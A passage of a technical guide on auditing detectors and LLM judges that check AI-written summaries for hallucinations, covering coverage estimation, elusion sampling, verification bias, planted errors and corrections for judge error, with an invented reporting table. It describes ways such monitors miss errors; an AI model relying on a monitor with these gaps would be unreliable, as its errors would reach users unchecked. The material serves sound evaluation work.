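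The same multiplication applies when lawyers search large collections for documents they must hand over to the other side. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a search in three stages: keywords narrow the collection, software picks out likely documents, and people review those. If each stage finds 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the whole process finds 34%. Checking summaries also ends with human review, since a flag helps only if someone acts on it. If reviewers correct 90% of the errors the detector flags, the 42% falls to 38%.

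Scope can also shrink because a detector skips tables and scanned pages, or cuts off a source that exceeds its input limit. The James v. Cerebras agreement requires the parties to list the document types that their AI cannot process and to explain how they will review them instead. An audit report can include a similar list.

The categories in a judge's instructions also limit its scope. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an LLM judge that checked conversations with a food-ordering agent. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems in the transcripts, and 15 of them were in areas where the judge had no category, such as keeping track of the customer's order. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

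In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about such faulty orders or confirmations, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". None of the notes led to a flag, because the developers had never connected the judge's scores to the gate. Auditors should therefore measure coverage on the flags that staff receive, and trace what happens to an error that the model detects but has no category for.

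### Why unflagged claims need checking

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 claims, or about 105 summaries with 95 claims each. The detector flags 1,000 claims, and experts find that 200 of these are wrong. Its precision is 20%, but its recall is unknown, because those 200 could be all the errors in the summaries or only a small fraction of them.

The experts then check a random 450 of the 9,000 unflagged claims and find nine errors, or 2%. If the other unflagged claims have the same error rate, the detector missed about 180 errors:

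coverage = 200 / (200 + 9,000 × 9/450) = 200/380 = 53%

With only nine errors in the sample, the true share of errors among unflagged claims could plausibly be between 1.06% and 3.76%. This is a 95% interval by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when a share is small. That range corresponds to between 95 and 338 missed errors, so coverage is between 37% and 68%.

The interval is wide even though the experts found 209 errors in total, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the nine errors in the sample of unflagged claims. Doubling that sample to 900 claims would narrow the interval to 41–64% if it contained 18 errors. Checking the flagged claims a second time would hardly change the interval.

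### The elusion test in legal document review

In legal document review, the "null set" is the set of documents that a search excluded, and the "elusion rate" is the share of them that are relevant. In James v. Cerebras, the parties agreed to randomly sample the documents that the AI excluded, using a sample large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. They expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

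A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. The detector above has an elusion rate of 2%, which would meet the 3% limit, yet it missed almost half of the errors. Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. The rate is useful only when auditors convert it into a number of missed items and compare that with the number found. In an example from *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 put recall between 83% and 99%.

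Dimm showed that calculating recall this way takes as much document review as measuring it directly with the same certainty. For summaries, measuring recall directly means checking random claims until enough errors turn up. At the example's error rate of 3.8%, experts would have to check about 2,500 claims to find 96 errors.

Auditors should also recheck claims that the detector flagged but a member of staff dismissed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, the sample ordered in a 2018 US case about chicken prices combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert then judged all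 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

Grossman and Cormack consider it essential that reviewers not know how someone else classified a document, because that knowledge influences them. An expert who sees a detector's flag may likewise look harder for an error. Blinding an audit of summaries means mixing flagged and unflagged claims in random order and hiding the detector's scores and explanations.

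Courts do not always require such tests. *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, an article by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes one US court that declined to require disclosure of quality metrics and another in the same district that ordered a party to produce a sample.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers face the same problem when only patients who test positive get a more reliable second test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they rarely learn which of the other men have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this practice makes a test's recall and false-alarm rate both look too high.

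An audit of summaries can produce both distortions if it pools all the claims the experts checked. In the example, they checked 1,450 claims and found 209 errors, 200 of them flagged, so recall would seem to be 96% instead of 53%. They also confirmed 1,241 correct claims, 800 of them flagged, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%. The real rate is about 8%, because roughly 9,620 of the 10,000 claims are correct.

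The remedy is to weight each checked claim by the number of claims it represents. The experts checked one in 20 of the unflagged claims, so each unflagged claim they checked counts 20 times, and each flagged claim counts once. The Begg and Greenes method, a standard correction in medicine, works on the same principle. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the method uses the proportions among people who had the reliable test to estimate how many of the others have the disease.

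Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Corrections also become unstable when a test misses few cases, according to the simulation study with the prostate example. If the 450 unflagged claims had contained no errors, estimated coverage would be 100%. One error would lower it to 91%, and two to 83%.

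### How many errors an audit needs

The margin of error for coverage depends on the number of errors of that type, not the number of summaries. For a random sample of errors, the number needed for a margin m is at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m²

A margin of 20 points requires about 24 errors, 10 points about 96, and 5 points about 384. These figures are for a detector that catches about half of the errors, where the coverage estimate is least certain. They are too low when some of the errors come from a weighted sample of unflagged claims, as the interval of 37–68% shows.

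Perfect results on a few errors are weak evidence. A detector that catches all 30 wrong dates in a sample could still miss close to 10% of such errors, because one that misses 9.5% of them would have a 5% chance of catching all 30.

Rare error types require very large audits. Asgari and colleagues found 56 negation errors in about 13,000 sentences of clinical notes. At that rate, experts would have to check about 22,000 sentences, from about 770 notes, to find 96 negation errors. Finding as many false causes would take more than 2,000 notes.

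A sample of about 2,400 gives a margin of 2 percentage points of the whole collection at 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful for something that occurs in 0.4% of claims. Grossman and Cormack criticise the widespread belief that such a sample can estimate any quantity to within 2%. When something turns up in 48 of 2,400 sampled items, the interval runs from 1.48% to 2.65%, so the estimated number could be off by about a third.

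Organisations in one sector can pool their errors to get a large enough sample, but only if they use the same summariser and detector on similar documents. Otherwise, the pooled coverage figure may not be accurate for any of them.

Errors also tend to cluster, since a confusing source can cause several in one summary, so claims from the same summary provide less information than claims from different ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a model to compare reviews of scientific papers, dealt with clustering by resampling whole papers. It drew 10,000 random samples of papers with replacement, recalculated the result for each sample, and used the middle 95% of the results as its interval. An audit can resample whole summaries in the same way.

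### Planting rare errors

Planted errors can supply the missing examples. Auditors take a claim that the experts have confirmed as correct, change one detail, and run the detector on the altered summary. They can create 96 negation errors this way without reading hundreds of extra notes. They should spread the errors over the whole summary, because natural errors are often more common near the end. They must also keep the altered summaries away from anyone who might use them. An equal number of harmless edits can serve as a control.

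Krishna and colleagues planted name errors and negations in 50 units of human-written story summaries. They also adjusted the surrounding text so that it did not contradict the planted error, because a detector could otherwise catch the error from the contradiction within the summary.

Coverage refers to natural errors, so auditors have to test whether planted errors are a fair substitute. They can start with an error type that occurs naturally often enough to compare the two. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 80 natural errors in numbers (75%) and 90 of 100 planted ones (90%). The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 26, so the planted errors are easier to catch. Recall on planted negations then probably overstates recall on natural ones too.

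Another test is to show experts pairs of errors of the same type, one natural and one planted, and ask which is which. If they pick the planted one in 65 of 100 pairs, the planted errors differ noticeably from natural ones. Neither test is conclusive for a rare type. Planted numerical errors may closely resemble natural ones while planted causal errors, such as the bouquet that supposedly led to a dinner invitation in *LongNovel*, do not. Recall on planted errors therefore belongs in a separate column of the report.

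### How reliable the experts are

Human reviewers miss errors too, which makes coverage look better than it is. In the example, if the experts noticed only 80% of the errors among unflagged claims, the nine they found would mean there were about 11 in the sample and 225 among all unflagged claims. Coverage would be 47% instead of 53%, assuming they missed none among the flagged claims.

Reviewers agree more closely when they judge a summary in small units. Krishna and colleagues had three people judge each of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers, either as a whole or clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between reviewers' scores from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. These figures measure agreement on how much of a summary is correct. Reviewers may agree less on the type of each error,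 so an audit should report agreement for each type.

Highlighting relevant passages in the source did not help. In the test with planted errors, reviewers judged 93% of units correctly without highlights and 92% with them. Most of the reviewers who answered a questionnaire thought they had to read the whole source. The sources were stories of about 5,000 words, so an audit of 80-page reports may have to accept less thorough reading or divide the work among people who each know a few sources well.

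At least two experts should judge some of the claims independently. When Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people label 80 conversations, the first reported defects in 15 and the second in nine, with eight flagged by both. Of the eight conversations that only one of them flagged, seven had real defects, so the second annotator found at most nine of at least 15 defective conversations. Auditors can measure each expert's recall the same way as the detector's, by hiding planted errors among the claims.

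### Weighting by severity

Treating all errors alike can hide the failures that matter most. Krishna and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation of their own method, and note that some details, such as the treatment and the outcome in a summary of a medical study, are critical. A weighted measure is

weighted coverage = total weight of caught errors / total weight of all errors

If a detector catches 15 of 16 minor errors and one of four major ones, its unweighted coverage is 80%. If each major error counts five times as much as a minor one, weighted coverage is 20/36, or 56%. If it counts ten times as much, weighted coverage is 45%. The weights are a judgement about harm. Auditors should choose them before seeing the results and always publish the unweighted counts for major errors, so that readers can apply their own weights.

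Experts should rate severity without knowing whether the detector caught the error. They should then read the major errors it missed, since these may have something in common. Grossman and Cormack argue that a search that systematically leaves out an important kind of document is deficient whatever its recall. A detector that misses every reversed test result would be deficient for the same reason.

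### Letting an LLM judge do some of the checking

An LLM judge could check all 9,000 unflagged claims, whereas the experts can check only a few hundred. But its count of errors would be wrong, because it misses some errors and marks some correct claims. If it has recall r and false-alarm rate a, and the true share of errors is θ, it marks a share

p = rθ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists introduced in 1978 and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

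θ = (p − a) / (r − a)

Suppose the judge marks 270 of the 9,000 claims (3%) as errors, and on a set of claims labelled by experts it has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. The corrected share of errors is (0.03 − 0.015) / (0.80 − 0.015) = 1.9%, or about 172 missed errors instead of 270.

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 2.5%, the estimate would fall to 58 missed errors, and estimated coverage would rise from 54% to 78%. Experts would have to label about 2,300 correct claims to measure a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point. They could estimate the share of missed errors about as precisely without any judge by checking 2,300 unflagged claims instead.

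To reduce labelling, Lee and colleagues start with about ten correct and ten incorrect items, then add more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In one of their scenarios, about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. That width is adequate for estimating an accuracy of 60%, but much too wide for an error rate of 2%.

A correction calculated for one summariser may not work for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as r − a, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting the results for both models with one set of labels could reverse their apparent ranking. A judge's recall probably also differs between error types, so an audit needs a separate correction for each type.

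Prediction-powered inference uses the judge more cautiously. It starts from the experts' result on a random sample and adjusts it according to how typical that sample was in the judge's eyes. In the version called PPI++,

estimate = experts' error rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ is small when the judge is poor. For example, the experts might find errors in 2% of the 450 sampled claims, while the judge marks 3.4% of that sample and 3.0% of all 9,000 claims as errors. If λ is 0.5, the estimated error rate is 1.8%, or 162 missed errors. With the judge described above, the 450 expert labels would give about the same precision as 700 without a judge.

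Fiedler found that PPI++ held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was weak. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled items differ from the rest, while the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as r and a stay the same. Drawing the labelled claims at random from the audited summaries prevents the bias, so PPI++ is the better choice for most audits.

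Neither method gains information from a judge that marks nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei note that when p is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the true error rate. In that case, PPI++ returns the experts' result. The judge should also come from a different model family than the detector, because two similar models may accept the same false claims.

### Measuring omissions separately

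Experts should check for omissions in a separate random sample, working from the source to the summary. They should list the key facts in each source before they open the summaries, because a summary's content could influence which facts they choose.

Coverage for omissions is the share of key facts missing from the summaries that the organisation's checks report. Suppose experts list ten key facts in each of 60 sources, and 120 of the 600 are missing from the summaries. A detector that checks only the claims in the summaries will report none of them, so its coverage is 0 of 120, with an interval of 0–3%. Changing the detector's threshold would not improve its coverage, because it does not check for missing facts.

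Experts will probably agree less about omissions than about hallucinations, because they must judge what is important as well as what is true. Krishna and colleagues caution that their results on clause-level judgements may not apply to judgements of importance. For some of the sources, two experts could separately list the key facts, and the audit could report omissions of facts on both lists separately from omissions of facts on only one. Planting an omission is easy, since it only requires deleting a key fact from a complete summary.

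### Reducing the cost

Experts may not have time to read hundreds of long documents, but they can check claims faster if they check many per summary. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, reviewers without highlights took a median of 116 seconds per unit for the first five units of a summary, but 41 seconds over all units, because they came to know the story. At these speeds, 450 claims would take about 14 hours if the experts checked only a few per summary, and about five hours if they checked many. An 80-page source would take longer.

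Checking many claims from a few summaries is faster but yields less information than checking a few claims from many summaries. Survey statisticians estimate the loss by dividing the number of claims checked by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per summary and ρ measures how similar claims in the same summary are. If ρ is 0.05, checking all 86 unflagged claims in each of five summaries (430 in total) gives about as much information as 82 independent claims. Checking four or five claims in each of 105 summaries takes about three times as long but gives as much information as nearly 400 independent claims.

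Labelling only part of each summary also has limits. Krishna and colleagues found that judging half of the units gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them, but increased the variation between reviewers by 30–40%. They also warn that partial labelling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. This did not affect 2023 systems, which made many errors, but it could matter for newer models that make fewer.

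Stratified sampling reduces the number of checks needed by sampling more heavily from the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged claims scored just below the detector's threshold and contain 120 of the 180 missed errors. With the best split between this group and the other 8,000 claims, about 290 checks would give the same precision as 450 checks of randomly chosen claims. Each group needs its own weight in the calculation, and auditors must still check some of the claims that look safe, or they could never find errors that the detector scores as safe.

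Auditors can also use the groups to target a particular error type. When a summary drops a "not", the summary alone doesn't show that the word is missing, but the matching source passage still contains it. Auditors could check more of the claims whose closest source passages include "not", "never" or "failed to". In the inspection summary, those claims would include "The operator notified the regulator".

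The flagged claims may need little extra work, because staff have to review them anyway. Independently checking 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims would estimate their error rate to within about 4 percentage points. Most of the extra work is then checking the sample of unflagged claims, which also determines how precise the coverage figure is.

### A sample reporting table

The table below uses invented figures to show how an audit could report its results. It covers the same 10,000 claims, but the experts checked 1,800 of the 9,000 unflagged claims instead of 450, so each error found among them represents five errors. The detector works mainly on names, numbers and dates.

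Overall coverage is again 53%, with a narrower interval of 45–61%, but it ranges from 14% for lost qualifications to 78% for numbers. Even with four times as many unflagged claims, the intervals for single types are too wide to show whether the detector handles numbers better than dates, though they are narrow enough to show that it misses most negation errors. The detector caught 66% of planted additions but only 33% of natural ones, so the planted result should not replace the natural one. There is no total for planted errors, because the auditors chose how many of each type to plant.

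A correct claim has no error type, so false alarms don't fit into the rows, but the audit can report them by the claim's content. Here the detector flagged 500 of about 3,000 correct claims that contain a number (17%) and 300 of about 6,620 other correct claims (5%), or 8% overall. The row for omissions uses the separate sample of 600 key facts.

| Error type | Errors among 1,000 flagged claims | Errors among 1,800 unflagged claims | Estimated total | Coverage (95% interval) | Planted errors caught |
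|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 60 | 4 | 80 | 75% (54–89%) | 44 of 50 |
| Number | 70 | 4 | 90 | 78% (58–90%) | 43 of 50 |
| Date | 30 | 2 | 40 | 75% (45–92%) | 41 of 50 |
| Negation | 5 | 4 | 25 | 20% (9–39%) | 14 of 50 |
| Relation or action | 10 | 5 | 35 | 29% (15–48%) | 18 of 50 |
| Cause or order | 5 | 5 | 30 | 17% (8–32%) | 9 of 50 |
| Unsupported addition | 15 | 6 | 45 | 33% (19–52%) | 33 of 50 |
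| Lost qualification | 5 | 6 | 35 | 14% (7–27%) | 8 of 50 |
| All hallucinations | 200 | 36 | 380 | 53% (45–61%) | No total |
| Major hallucinations only | 30 | 14 | 100 | 30% (20–42%) | No total |
| Omission (separate sample) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 120 in the sample | 0% (0–3%) | 0 of 50 |
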